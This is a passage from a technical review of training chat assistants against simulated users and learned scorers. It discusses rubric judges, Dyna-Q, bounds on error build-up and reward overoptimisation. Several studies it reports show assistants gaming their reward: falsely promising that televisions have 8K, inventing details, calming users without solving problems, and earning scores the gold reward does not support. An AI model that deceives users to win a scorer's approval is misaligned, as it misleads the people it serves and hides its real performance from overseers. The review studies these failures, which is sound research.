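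Probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give a score of 2.5. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this score has a fixed scale. However, users also complain when an assistant correctly refuses a dangerous request, and the researchers had to correct 572 labels from such complaints. Without that correction, their smaller model's accuracy on prompts where refusal was right fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains the assistant itself on real users' replies. The judge in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) predicts one particular person's reaction. It receives a profile and a memory of the user along with the conversation, and gives a 4 or 5 only if the answer passes that user's own threshold for satisfaction.

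### Grading against a rubric

Scoring a single answer can leave out its later effects. If a bank's AI assistant asks a customer which of two cards is missing, the question is worth little by itself but may save the customer a week. Developers can instead simulate the conversation and score the outcome.

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight practice environments in which an assistant interacts with a simulated user. In one, the assistant has to work out the hidden explanation of a strange story. A judge model receives the true explanation and a list of weighted criteria, and marks the assistant's version 0, 0.5 or 1 on each. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, an explanation that is right on the first criterion and half right on the second scores 0.85. The assistant earns only the improvement over its previous best score, so if that was 0.5, it would earn 0.35.

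The rewards from each turn then have to become one score for the conversation. The researchers either added them up or counted later rewards for less:

conversation score = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With the discount factor γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full on the first turn but as 0.66 on the fifth. When GPT-4o played the user, the larger of two assistants did better with discounting, averaging 0.565 across the eight environments compared with 0.508 without it.

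This judge can penalise a fluent but false response because it is given the right answer. In another environment, which has no right answer, the assistant argues against a claim that the simulated user strongly agrees with. After each argument, the user reports its position on a seven-point scale. The reward is the number of steps moved towards disagreement, divided by six, so getting the user to "neutral" earns 0.5. The simulated user is instructed to be critical and to point out fallacies, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the assistant's evidence is real, so an invented statistic that the user accepts earns as much as a true one.

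A rubric can also give full marks to a message that doesn't help the customer. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) includes a case in which a customer asks where an overdue food order is. The assistant apologizes several times, offers a coupon, and then says that the company does not give refunds. The judge, using a rubric written from the company's point of view, gave that last message 100 out of 100 on all four dimensions for firmly refusing unreasonable demands. The customer answered, "This is literally useless." Two replies later, the assistant promised a refund.

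### Grading the conversation that would follow

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score an answer by simulating what comes after it. From the same point in a conversation, a model playing the user and the assistant continue for a few turns, several times over. The score of the answer is the average of

match with a reference solution − length penalty + judge's score

over these possible futures. The match depends on the task: whether a program passes its tests, for example, or how closely a document resembles a published article. The penalty grows with the amount of text up to a maximum of 1, and the judge rates qualities such as engagement from 0 to 1.

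Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant for a replacement card, and the correct outcome is that the card goes to the customer's new address. The assistant could order the card immediately or first ask whether the address on file is still right. If one in four simulated futures ends correctly after ordering immediately, with a penalty of 0.1 and a judge's score of 0.5, that action scores 0.25 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.65. If three in four end correctly after asking first, with a penalty of 0.2 and a judge's score of 0.7, that action scores 0.75 − 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.25. A score based only on the assistant's next message would probably have been higher for ordering immediately, which seems more helpful.

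Wu and colleagues show such a reversal in a programming task. One answer supplied complete code based on guesses about what the user wanted, and the other asked questions first. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated the code higher, but the questions scored higher when later turns of the conversation were simulated, especially two or three turns ahead. The researchers recommend simulating two turns to balance accuracy against computation.

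This approach has better evidence from human users than most. In a study where 201 participants wrote documents with an assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant than with the original model, and people finished 10.4% sooner. Some complained that the trained assistant asked for information they had already given. In simulated document tasks, one version of the training raised the judge's rating for interactivity from 46 to 92 out of 100, but raised similarity to the reference document only from 32.2 to 36.8. The assistant evidently learned, in part, to converse in ways that judges like.

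The score does not reflect anything that happens after the last simulated turn. It also needs a reference solution, which is easy to find for a mathematics problem but does not exist for most of the bank's conversations. Without one, the score would consist of the length penalty and the judge's opinion.

When a whole conversation gets a single score, the training algorithm also has to decide which messages deserve the credit. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, train an extra model to predict the final score, and use it to estimate how much each of the assistant's turns contributed. If R is the score of the conversation and c_k is the estimate for turn k, the turn receives

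R × e^(c_k/η) / (sum of e^(c_j/η) over all turns j)

where η controls how evenly the turns share the credit. With a conversation score of 0.8, three turns with estimates of 2, 1 and 0, and η at 1, the rewards are about 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. This speeds up learning but adds no new knowledge about the customer. If the 0.8 was undeserved, the method distributes an undeserved reward more efficiently.

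### Asking the simulated user how it feels

The simulated user can also be the scorer. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a persona, a background, a goal and a hidden intention, and has it talk to an assistant about troubles such as academic stress or a quarrel. After each reply, the model works through how that person would feel, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 and writes the next message. The assistant's reward is the final emotion score divided by 100, so a conversation that ends at 75 receives 0.75 whether the user started at 40 or 90.

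After this training, a small assistant that reasoned before replying improved from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark of emotional support conversations. The same kind of simulated user, run by the same model, supplied both the training rewards and the benchmark scores, so the result mainly shows that the assistant learned to satisfy that simulated user. The researchers call the rewards verifiable because the score follows from explicit reasoning steps, but this doesn't establish that a real person would have felt the same way. They cite earlier work in which the score correlated strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships.

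Another model labelled the support strategies in the assistant's replies and found that praise and deep empathy became much more common, with deep empathy increasing about eightfold. Advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. Wang, Ma and colleagues see this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, and for someone who wants comfort they may be right. They also found that advice went from lowering the user's emotion score to raising it in the best-performing version, which suggests better timing. But the reward measures only how the simulated person feels at the end of the conversation. For example, a bank customer whose card was stolen may calm down after a kind conversation even though nobody has blocked the card.

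The strictness of the simulated user also affects how well an assistant learns. The researchers built a more reserved user that accepted 33.1% of the assistant's strategies instead of 52.4%. Assistants trained with it did worse, even when tested with the stricter user (among assistants that reasoned first, 44.7 against 59.6), probably because an unskilled assistant rarely earned any reward from it and so had little to learn from. Making a simulated person harder to please is therefore not a simple fix for models' tendency to rate generously.

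### False answers that the user would not notice

All the methods that predict a user's reaction can give a high score to a false answer if the user would believe it. When the bank's assistant promises the card for tomorrow, the customer has no reason to doubt it, so an accurate predictor will predict a thank-you. Improving the predictor does not help, because a real customer would also say thank you.

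Meta's researchers trained a model to predict which of an assistant's messages would get a heart reaction from users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that the model often gave high scores to warm farewells but was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. The researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the damage in a simulated shop. The assistant could see a table of product features that the customer could not. A larger model played the customer, decided what to buy and judged the service. The researchers also calculated the customer's actual benefit: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. As training went on, the simulated customer's satisfaction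 rose steadily while the actual benefit fell below zero. In one case, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and the trained assistant falsely claimed that two of the three televisions had it.

To address this, they had the simulated customer score the assistant only after buying the product and finding out whether it met the requirement. An assistant trained this way told the same customer that none of the televisions had 8K. The researchers then tested both kinds of assistant with 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning what they had bought.

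| | Score before the outcome | Score after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating at the time | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating once they knew the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The columns show when the simulated customer gave its score during training. People rated the two assistants almost equally at first, so the bank could not have identified the one misleading customers even from real customers' ratings at the end of the chat.

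Delayed scoring depends on where the outcome comes from. In the simulated shop, the researchers had written the product table, so the software could look up whether a television had 8K. The bank could do the same with the courier's records if it connected them to the scorer. Otherwise, a model has to guess what happened. Liang and colleagues argue that even inaccurate guesses remove the incentive to mislead, as long as they don't depend on what the assistant told the customer. If the model that simulates the outcome treats the promise as fact, the card arrives the next day in the simulation and the false promise gets a 5 again.

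## Training on simulated exchanges and how prediction errors build up

With a user predictor and a scorer, a developer can train an assistant on simulated conversations. Each predicted message becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so an early mistake can affect every turn after it.

### Practising between real conversations

The idea is older than today's language models. Peng, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Dyna-Q*, trained an assistant to book cinema tickets, starting from 280 recorded conversations. Their user predictor was a small neural network. Given the state of the conversation and the assistant's last action, it predicted the user's response, the reward and whether the user would end the conversation, so it was also the scorer. Training repeated four steps:

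1. The assistant talks to a real user, and the software stores every turn with its reward.
2. The assistant learns from a sample of the stored turns.
3. The predictor learns from the same store, which brings its predictions closer to what real users do.
4. The assistant holds K conversations with the predictor and learns from those as well.

A successful booking earned 80 points, a failure cost 40, and every turn cost 1 to encourage short conversations. The assistant kept an estimate of how valuable each possible action was, and training moved the estimate towards

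reward now + 0.95 × highest estimated value of any action in the next turn

If the predictor wrongly awards 80 points for a ticket on the wrong date, the value of the last action moves towards 80, that of the action before it towards 76, and that of the one before that towards 72 (ignoring the penalty for each turn). A single wrong reward can therefore teach the assistant a series of wrong steps.

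In most of the tests, a hand-written program stood in for the real user. After 100 conversations with this program, an assistant that skipped step 4 completed 42.6% of bookings. One that also held ten simulated conversations for every real one completed 66.2%, and one with ten times as many real conversations completed 79.4%. Practice with the predictor gave about two-thirds of the improvement that the extra real conversations gave. The researchers then repeated the training with people. After 150 conversations, the assistants completed 40.8% of bookings without simulated practice and 64.2% with it.

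After 300 conversations, the assistant completed 78.4% of bookings with step 3. It completed 64.1% when the researchers skipped that step and left the predictor as it was at the start, and 64.8% with no practice at all. The comparison may exaggerate the harm from not updating the predictor, because the initial predictor had learned from people while the test user was a program. Even with regular updates, poor simulated conversations helped a beginner but were likely to hurt an assistant that had already become good, so Peng and colleagues reduced K late in training.

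### Selecting the simulated conversations

Reducing K by hand requires someone to guess when the predictor has stopped being useful. Su, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminative Deep Dyna-Q*, tried to automate this decision with a detector that estimates the probability that a conversation is real. The assistant practised only on simulated conversations with an estimate between 0.45 and 0.55, which the detector rated about as likely to be real as simulated. The detector and the predictor both kept learning from new real conversations.

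The table shows the share of bookings completed when the assistant trained on about nine simulated conversations for each real one. A program again played the real user, and each figure comes from only 150 test conversations.

| Practice | After 100 rounds | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 70.0% | 78.7% |
| Predictor never updated | 34.7% | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Predictor updated | 57.3% | 55.3% | 48.0% |
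| Updated, with detector | 63.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| Updated, with untrained detector | 71.3% | 84.0% | 74.0% |

The assistant that practised with an outdated predictor eventually failed every test. The detector seems to have prevented most of the decline, but an untrained detector, which could not recognise a realistic conversation, did even better, so chance or some side effect of the filtering must explain part of the benefit. By the end, the assistant that had never practised was ahead of all the others, so in this experiment simulation mainly sped up early learning.

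Wu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Switch-based Active Deep Dyna-Q*, also chose which conversations to simulate. They divided users' goals into categories and estimated how often the assistant failed in each. Before each simulated conversation, the software drew a random number for each category from a bell curve centred on its estimated failure rate, then picked the category with the highest number. The curve was wider for categories with fewer tests, so the assistant practised both the categories it often failed and those that had rarely been tested. A second model scored the quality of the simulated conversations, and training switched back to real users when the quality fell below a threshold.

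This assistant completed 85.3% of bookings after 200 rounds, compared with 67.3% without practice and 60.0% with nine unselected simulations per real conversation. After 300 rounds, the figures were 78.0%, 76.7% and 37.3%. The assistant had lost nearly all of its advantage over training without practice, but it had avoided the collapse seen with unselected simulations.

If the bank chose simulated exchanges by failure rate, its assistant would practice more on disputed payments than on opening hours. The bank would still need to know where the assistant fails, and a failure rate based on the predictor's rewards would miss false promises that please customers.

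### Freezing the user predictor

Current systems often leave out the updates that Deep Dyna-Q relied on. In *MIMESIS*, Meta's researchers trained a predictor on human conversations and kept it unchanged while an assistant trained with it. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also fine-tuned the predictor and froze it before training the assistant.

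A frozen predictor is simpler to run and makes scores from different weeks easier to compare. It is also far better than the small network of 2018, which had learned from little more than a few hundred conversations about cinema tickets, so a fall to 0% is unlikely. But the predictor does not change as the assistant does. If the bank's assistant starts to offer refunds, a predictor trained without examples of such offers has to extrapolate how customers will react.

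The bank could update its predictor with little extra work, because its real customers write the next message anyway. Last week's conversations show how customers reacted to the assistant as it was then, but not how they would have reacted to the three replies that nobody saw. The conversations also rarely include a verdict on how the assistant did, so the bank would need reviewers to provide new scores. In Deep Dyna-Q's human tests, people reported at the end of each conversation whether the booking had succeeded, so the researchers could update the predicted reward along with the predicted response.

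The choice of frozen predictor can make a task much easier or harder. In *MIMESIS*, a GPT-5.5 assistant completed 82.4% to 84.4% of customer-service tasks when leading models from three companies played the customer. With two small general models as the customer, its success rates were about 15 and 16 points below the 63.6% reported for real users. With predictors trained to imitate users, its success rates were within 10.3 points of that figure. However, Zhou and colleagues also measured 63.6% when people dealt with a GPT-5.2 assistant. If *MIMESIS* reused that result, part of the gap between simulated and real users comes from comparing two different assistants.

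### How errors add up over a conversation

Wang and colleagues worked out how far an assistant's simulated results can be from its real ones. The return is the total reward in a conversation, averaged over many conversations. Let H be the number of turns, R_max the largest reward possible in one turn (or the largest penalty, if that is bigger), and δᵢ the predictor's error at turn i, counting from 0. Then

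|real return − simulated return| ≤ R_max × sum over i from 0 to H − 1 of (H − i) × δᵢ

The error at one turn is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and real probabilities of every message the user could send. Suppose 60% of the bank's customers respond to a delay with a question, 30% with a complaint and 10% by leaving, and the predictor produces 65% questions, 25% complaints and 10% departures. The error is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.1. The error can range from 0 to 2.

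The proof compares the same assistant's conversations with real users and with simulated ones. The two sets of conversations start out identical, and after the first turn they differ by at most the predictor's first error. The second turn adds at most the predictor's second error, because putting both sets through the same assistant and the same predictor cannot increase the existing difference. The total difference at any point is therefore at most the sum of the errors so far.

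A difference in the conversations can change the average reward for a turn by at most R_max times that difference. The first error can affect the reward in all H turns, the second in H − 1 turns, and the last in only one, which gives the factor (H − i).

With an error of 0.1 at every turn and a conversation of five turns, the limit is

R_max × 0.1 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 1.5 R_max

The simulation could be wrong by up to 30% of the highest possible return, which is 5 R_max. In a ten-turn conversation, the sum in brackets is 55, so the limit is 5.5 R_max, or 55% of the possible 10 R_max. Doubling the length of the conversation makes the limit almost four times as large, even though the predictor is no worse at any single turn.

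This is an upper bound, and the real gap may be much smaller. Errors can cancel out, or a customer can correct a misunderstanding. The proof shows only that errors cannot accumulate faster than quadratically (in proportion to the square of the number of turns), although Wang and colleagues describe them as accumulating at that rate.

The bound is also too loose to use as a safety margin. The bank example sorted messages into three types, but the formula compares the probabilities of exact messages, so two wordings of the same complaint count as different. When a detector can nearly always tell simulated conversations from real ones, as in the clothes-shopping study, the difference between the two sets is close to its maximum of 2. At that level the bound allows any result, even if most of the difference is in spelling and politeness and has no effect on the rewards. The bound's practical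 lesson is that errors can grow larger in long simulated conversations than in short ones.

One limit on what the bound can show about training is its assumption that the reward is correct, or at least that the same rule scores both sets of conversations. If the scorer gives a false promise 5 out of 5 whether the customer is real or simulated, the two returns can match perfectly even though real customers never receive the cards they were promised.

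Second, the bound applies to a fixed assistant, and the errors in the formula are averages over that assistant's conversations with real users. Training changes the assistant and therefore its conversations. An error of 0.1, measured in January on polite and cautious replies, may rise to 0.4 by March if the assistant has learned to make bold offers. Training also pushes the assistant towards whatever earns a high reward in the simulation, including situations where the predictor is wrong in the assistant's favour.

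Suh and colleagues discuss the same problem and suggest starting each simulation from a point in a real conversation and predicting only a few turns. If the first eight turns of a ten-turn conversation are real and the predictor supplies the last two, an error of 0.1 per turn gives a limit of 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3 R_max for those two turns, instead of 5.5 R_max for the whole conversation. However, an assistant trained on two-turn simulations may not learn to ask a question whose benefit appears five turns later. Another suggestion is to collect new human conversations with the changed assistant from time to time and retrain the predictor on them. This repeats step 3 of Deep Dyna-Q and requires some of the human data collection that simulation was meant to avoid.

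### Doing without a predictor

A developer could avoid the predictor's errors by training only on recorded conversations. The assistant reads a real conversation up to some point, writes the next reply and receives a score for it. But the recording contains the previous assistant's replies, so the new assistant never sees the results of its own. If it gives a maths student a wrong step, it doesn't see the confused question that would follow. Wang and colleagues prove a second bound for this case. The formula is the same, except that δᵢ is now the difference between the new assistant's replies and those of the assistant in the recordings.

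They compared the options using a small model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, in conversations about maths problems and document editing. They scored maths by the share of correct final answers, and editing by BLEU, which counts the word sequences that the finished document shares with a reference version.

Without further training, the assistant got 82.3% of the maths problems right and scored 32.2 on editing. Training on recorded conversations raised these to 85.0% and 33.8. Practice with a general model prompted to play the user raised maths to 89.3% but lowered editing to 26.1 and made the conversations much longer. Practice with a fine-tuned predictor gave 91.5% and 34.6.

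The researchers blame the prompted predictor's tendency to accept wrong work and give away the right answer too early. The predictor could do this because it received the reference solution, which a real user would not have, along with the conversation. The drop in editing is the clearest result. The fine-tuned predictor's 2.2-point advantage in maths is within the variation between repeated runs.

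The training conversations came from a larger model, Qwen3-235B, playing the user, although the paper describes fine-tuning on "real human multi-turn interactions". The same model played the user in the final test and judged the maths answers, so the fine-tuned predictor had learned to imitate the test user. The experiment supports the claim that an assistant does better when its training users resemble its test users. Because no people took part, it does not show that the fine-tuned predictor resembled people.

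### Changing only the predictor

Suh and colleagues' experiment comes closest to settling whether a better user predictor makes a better assistant for people. They trained several copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with the same judge models, scoring instructions and training algorithm, and varied only the user predictor. All the predictors in the main comparison used the same underlying model, which was larger than the assistant.

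The simplest predictor was the model prompted to play a user with a certain goal. The second was the same except each conversation opened with a message from a real user. The third added a randomly chosen personality, such as an impatient user who wants fast answers. For the fourth, which also started from real opening messages, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the user's side of 268,636 real conversations with ChatGPT.

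The 283 participants in the human study each chose a topic for a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. They then worked on it for at least five turns with two anonymous assistants side by side. At every turn they picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. Participants made at least 450 such choices for each pair of assistants.

Training with the simplest predictor had no detectable benefit for people, who chose the resulting assistant over the untrained one 50.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). Training with the fine-tuned predictor had a modest but detectable benefit. That assistant won 58.1% of comparisons against the untrained one (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% against the one trained with the simplest predictor (53.4% to 61.1%). Participants often described the better assistant as more personal and attentive to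 context, though some found it too long-winded. They found the other thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points.

A test on WildBench separates the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of the real opening messages, which the human study does not do because its simplest predictor had neither. WildBench contains 1,024 difficult requests from real conversations, each with a checklist for judging the assistant's reply. Three models not used in the training applied the checklists. The table gives each assistant's win rate against the untrained assistant on WildBench, followed by its average score out of 100 in conversations with two different predictors.

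| Predictor used in training | WildBench win rate | Score with the simplest predictor | Score with a new fine-tuned predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Simplest prompt | 55.4% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| With real opening messages | 59.9% | 87.6 | 74.7 |
| With personalities as well | 61.3% | 87.6 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.8 |

Real opening messages account for about a third of the difference between the simplest predictor and the fine-tuned one. Adding personalities had little further effect. The fine-tuned predictor may have had some advantage in this test because WildBench comes from the same collection of conversations as its training data, although the researchers kept the two sets apart. That could be one reason its win rate was 68.4% here but only 58.1% with people.

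The benefit also depended on the task. Compared with the simplest predictor, the fine-tuned one raised the share of checklist items the assistant met by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing. In mathematics and programming, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those subjects depends mostly on finding the right answer, whereas a writing assistant has to keep adjusting to what the user wants.

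Using a larger model for the role-playing predictors did not produce better assistants. The researchers repeated the training with two newer models playing users with personalities, one of them more than twice as large as the original. The resulting assistants had win rates of 60.0% and 63.3% against the untrained assistant, statistically indistinguishable from the original 61.3%. Fine-tuned predictors did improve with size, with win rates of 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Nearly all of that gain came between 14 and 32 billion. A stronger fine-tuned model learns more from the same human conversations, but a stronger general model may write more fluently without becoming more like a user.

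### Testing with a different predictor

The last two columns of the table show that testing an assistant with the predictor that trained it can be misleading. With the simplest predictor, all four trained assistants scored between 87.6 and 88.7, which would have given a developer no reason to prefer one over another. The new fine-tuned predictor was trained on later conversations, mostly with newer versions of ChatGPT, and none of the assistants had been trained with it. With this predictor, scores ranged from 73.0 to 82.8, and the four assistants ranked in the same order as on WildBench.

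The gap also grew during the conversation. Suh and colleagues tested two of the assistants with the predictor they had fine-tuned for training. Both scored lower in longer conversations, but the scores of the one trained with a role-playing predictor fell faster. When the role-playing predictor supplied the user's side, the difference stayed roughly constant. We would expect this pattern if errors build up, because realistic follow-up messages lead to situations that the assistant trained with the role-playing predictor never practised. In the human study, the win rate of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned predictor also tended to rise in later turns, but the trend is uncertain because there were only about 90 choices per turn.

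The bank could easily test the assistant with a different predictor before every release, but this would detect only part of the problem. The assistant trained with the simplest predictor scored 73.0 with the new one, nearly 12 points more than the untrained assistant, and people still did not prefer it. Either the new predictor also responded too favorably, or the judge models gave high scores for something that people did not value, which changing the predictor cannot reveal.

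The main evidence that *MIMESIS* helps assistants comes from simulated exchanges. The researchers trained one assistant with GPT-5.5 playing the user and another with *MIMESIS*, then tested both in eight environments with nine other simulated users. The *MIMESIS*-trained assistant scored higher with all nine, by 1.46 to 4.55 points, and averaged 29.54 compared with 26.10. Because the nine models were quite different, it is unlikely that the assistant had merely adapted to one predictor's habits. No real users took part in this test, so it is unknown whether they would notice the improvement.

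The researchers raised the average further, to 31.09, by using the predictor's private reasoning. *MIMESIS* writes the imagined user's thoughts before writing the user's message. After a conversation, another model reads these thoughts and writes a short note on how each of the assistant's replies could have been better. Training then most strongly reinforces the words to which the assistant would have given a higher probability if it had read the note first. This gives the assistant much more detailed feedback than a single score. It also makes the assistant more dependent on the predictor, because the notes describe the thoughts of an imagined user and the bank's reviewers could not check them against a real customer.

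### Users who leave information out

If real users are less helpful than simulated ones, one remedy is to make the simulated users less helpful. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, tested this with assistants that look up orders or book hotels and restaurants. After a simulated user wrote a reply, each sentence had a 0%, 20% or 40% chance of being replaced by a marker for inaudible speech. The simulated user did not know which sentences were missing. This method changes how much the assistant hears without changing what the user knows or wants, whereas a prompt asking the user to be vague might change what the user knows or wants as well.

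The table shows the success rates of the larger of two assistants, Qwen3.5-4B, on a retail benchmark (τ²-bench) and a booking benchmark (ToolWOZ).

| Users in training | Retail, complete replies | Retail, 40% missing | Booking, complete replies | Booking, 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Complete replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 40% missing | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

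An assistant trained with complete replies lost 12.7 points on retail and 10.9 on booking when sentences were missing from the replies. Training with the same kind of gaps did not recover the loss. Neither mixing complete and incomplete replies nor gradually increasing the share of missing sentences recovered more than the variation between runs. Three runs of one configuration differed by up to 6.1 points, which is more than many of the differences between training methods in this field, including most of the gains from *MIMESIS*, although the scales differ.

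Telling the assistant to ask more questions did not help either. On the booking tasks, a prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made the assistant ask five times as often after a missing sentence, but its success rate changed by less than two points. The assistant was poor at recognising what it lacked, and listed as missing about half of the details it had already received. When the researchers replayed conversations from the point where something was lost, one request at the right moment helped far more than a request after every gap.

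Bao and colleagues concluded that the assistant needed better information about which of its actions had helped. The ordinary training method gives every message in a conversation the same credit. In their alternative, the assistant keeps a hidden note of what the task requires, what is still missing and what it has tried. Software then finds turns in different conversations where the notes describe the same situation and compares what happened next.

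Suppose three simulated conversations reach a point where the assistant knows the city and the number of guests but not the date. In one, it asks for the date, the booking succeeds, and the reward is 1. In the other two, it repeats a failed search and the reward is 0. The average reward is 0.33, so before scaling, asking for the date earns a credit of 0.67 and each repeated search loses 0.33.

With this method, training on incomplete replies became useful on the booking tasks. When 40% of sentences were missing, the smaller assistant succeeded 76.8% of the time, compared with 72.0% after ordinary training, and the larger one 81.5%, compared with 74.8%. Both also did better with complete replies. On the retail tasks, the larger assistant gained only 3.5 points. Part of the improvement may come from a short round of fine-tuning on 33 of the assistant's own conversations, which the ordinary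 method did not include. The smaller assistant's 4.8-point gain is also within the range the researchers treated as noise elsewhere. However, the new method had the highest or joint highest score in ten of the twelve comparisons, which would rarely happen by chance.

The missing sentences are more like words lost on a bad phone line than details a customer has held back. A customer who leaves out the date because the trip is still undecided will not supply it when asked, and one who has already explained the problem twice may become angry. To prepare its assistant for such customers, a bank would have to learn from real conversations what people leave out and how they respond when the assistant asks for it.

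## How the score separates from human judgement

Even with a perfect user predictor, the assistant would learn from a scorer that makes mistakes, and training makes those mistakes matter more. If the bank's scorer overrates warm promises, the error does little harm while the assistant rarely makes such promises. But each update makes them more common, so the scorer misjudges a growing share of exchanges. Overoptimisation is training that keeps raising the score after human-judged quality has stopped rising or begun to fall.

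### Optimising against a fixed scorer

Finding the point where quality starts to fall takes a great many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model in place of people. The score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward, stood in for true human judgement. This model labelled pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as better. The researchers used up to 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised an assistant against each smaller scorer and tracked the gold reward.

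They did this with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-n sampling, in which the assistant writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest score. To measure how far the answers had moved from those of the original assistant, they used KL divergence, the same measure of difference between two distributions that other researchers have applied to real and simulated users. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the results fitted two formulas:

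best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β log d)

The gold reward starts at zero, α sets how steeply it rises at first, and β sets how strongly the scorer's errors reduce it. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest gold reward, 1.0, when d is 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from about 22,000 raises d to 3 and lowers the gold reward to 0.75, even though the chosen answers have higher scores than before.

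The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger scorers had a smaller β, so quality held up for longer. Training scorers on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A larger assistant did not overoptimise sooner, but the researchers tested only two sizes.

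Gao and colleagues explain separately why true quality rises less than the score and why it eventually falls. Suppose a score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better, because high scores are partly due to lucky errors. Half the gain in score is error, but the chosen answers still improve. The researchers attribute the eventual fall mainly to answers unlike any in the scorer's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the scorer may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when they are already far too long.

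The problem also occurs in methods without a separate scorer, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of human judgement. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

More human data should postpone the decline, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

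achievable gain in gold reward ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer, and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The derivation treats the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a bell curve. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information about any others, so the scorer can at most identify the best of those 2M. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. Once K exceeds log M, moving the assistant further from its starting point adds no true quality and increases the effect of the scorer's errors on the assistant's answers.

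If each of the bank's 2,000 weekly reviews supplied one comparison, a year would supply 104,000. By this rule, the ceiling would be only about 23% higher with a year's data than with the first week's.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. Plain log M did about as well for the smallest scorer, so the steeply diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. The researchers selected or reweighted answers a model had already written, and did not train an assistant or use human preferences. Their theory also assumes that people choose the comparisons in advance, so it does not cover the common remedy of collecting new labels as the assistant changes.

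### What assistants learn to do for the extra score

A falling or flat curve does not reveal what the assistant is doing to earn its score. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, investigated this with an idea from economics. A firm seeks rent when it tries to gain from a regulator's decisions without producing anything of value. In their comparison the assistant is the firm, the scorer is the regulator, and rent is the part of the score that gold reward does not support. They measure it with a capture index:

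capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward ÷ gain in the scorer's reward)

Both gains are in standard deviations. If training raises the scorer's reward by 2 and gold reward by 1.2, the index is 0.4, which means that 40% of the apparent improvement is not matched by a gain in gold reward. An index of 0 means that gold reward rose as much as the scorer's reward, and an index above 1 means that gold reward fell.

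The main experiment used small assistants built on two model families, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, and one scorer from each family. The researchers trained both scorers on comparisons from a single pool and matched their accuracy at 79.8%. They trained every combination of assistant and scorer three times, for 600 steps. The gold reward was the average score from two larger reward models.

They also asked each assistant 300 questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented law, and 300 ordinary factual questions. The table shows the averages.

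| Assistant | Scorer | Capture index | Invented details | Left factual question unanswered | Answered it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | – | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Llama | None yet | – | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 30% | 98% | 2% |

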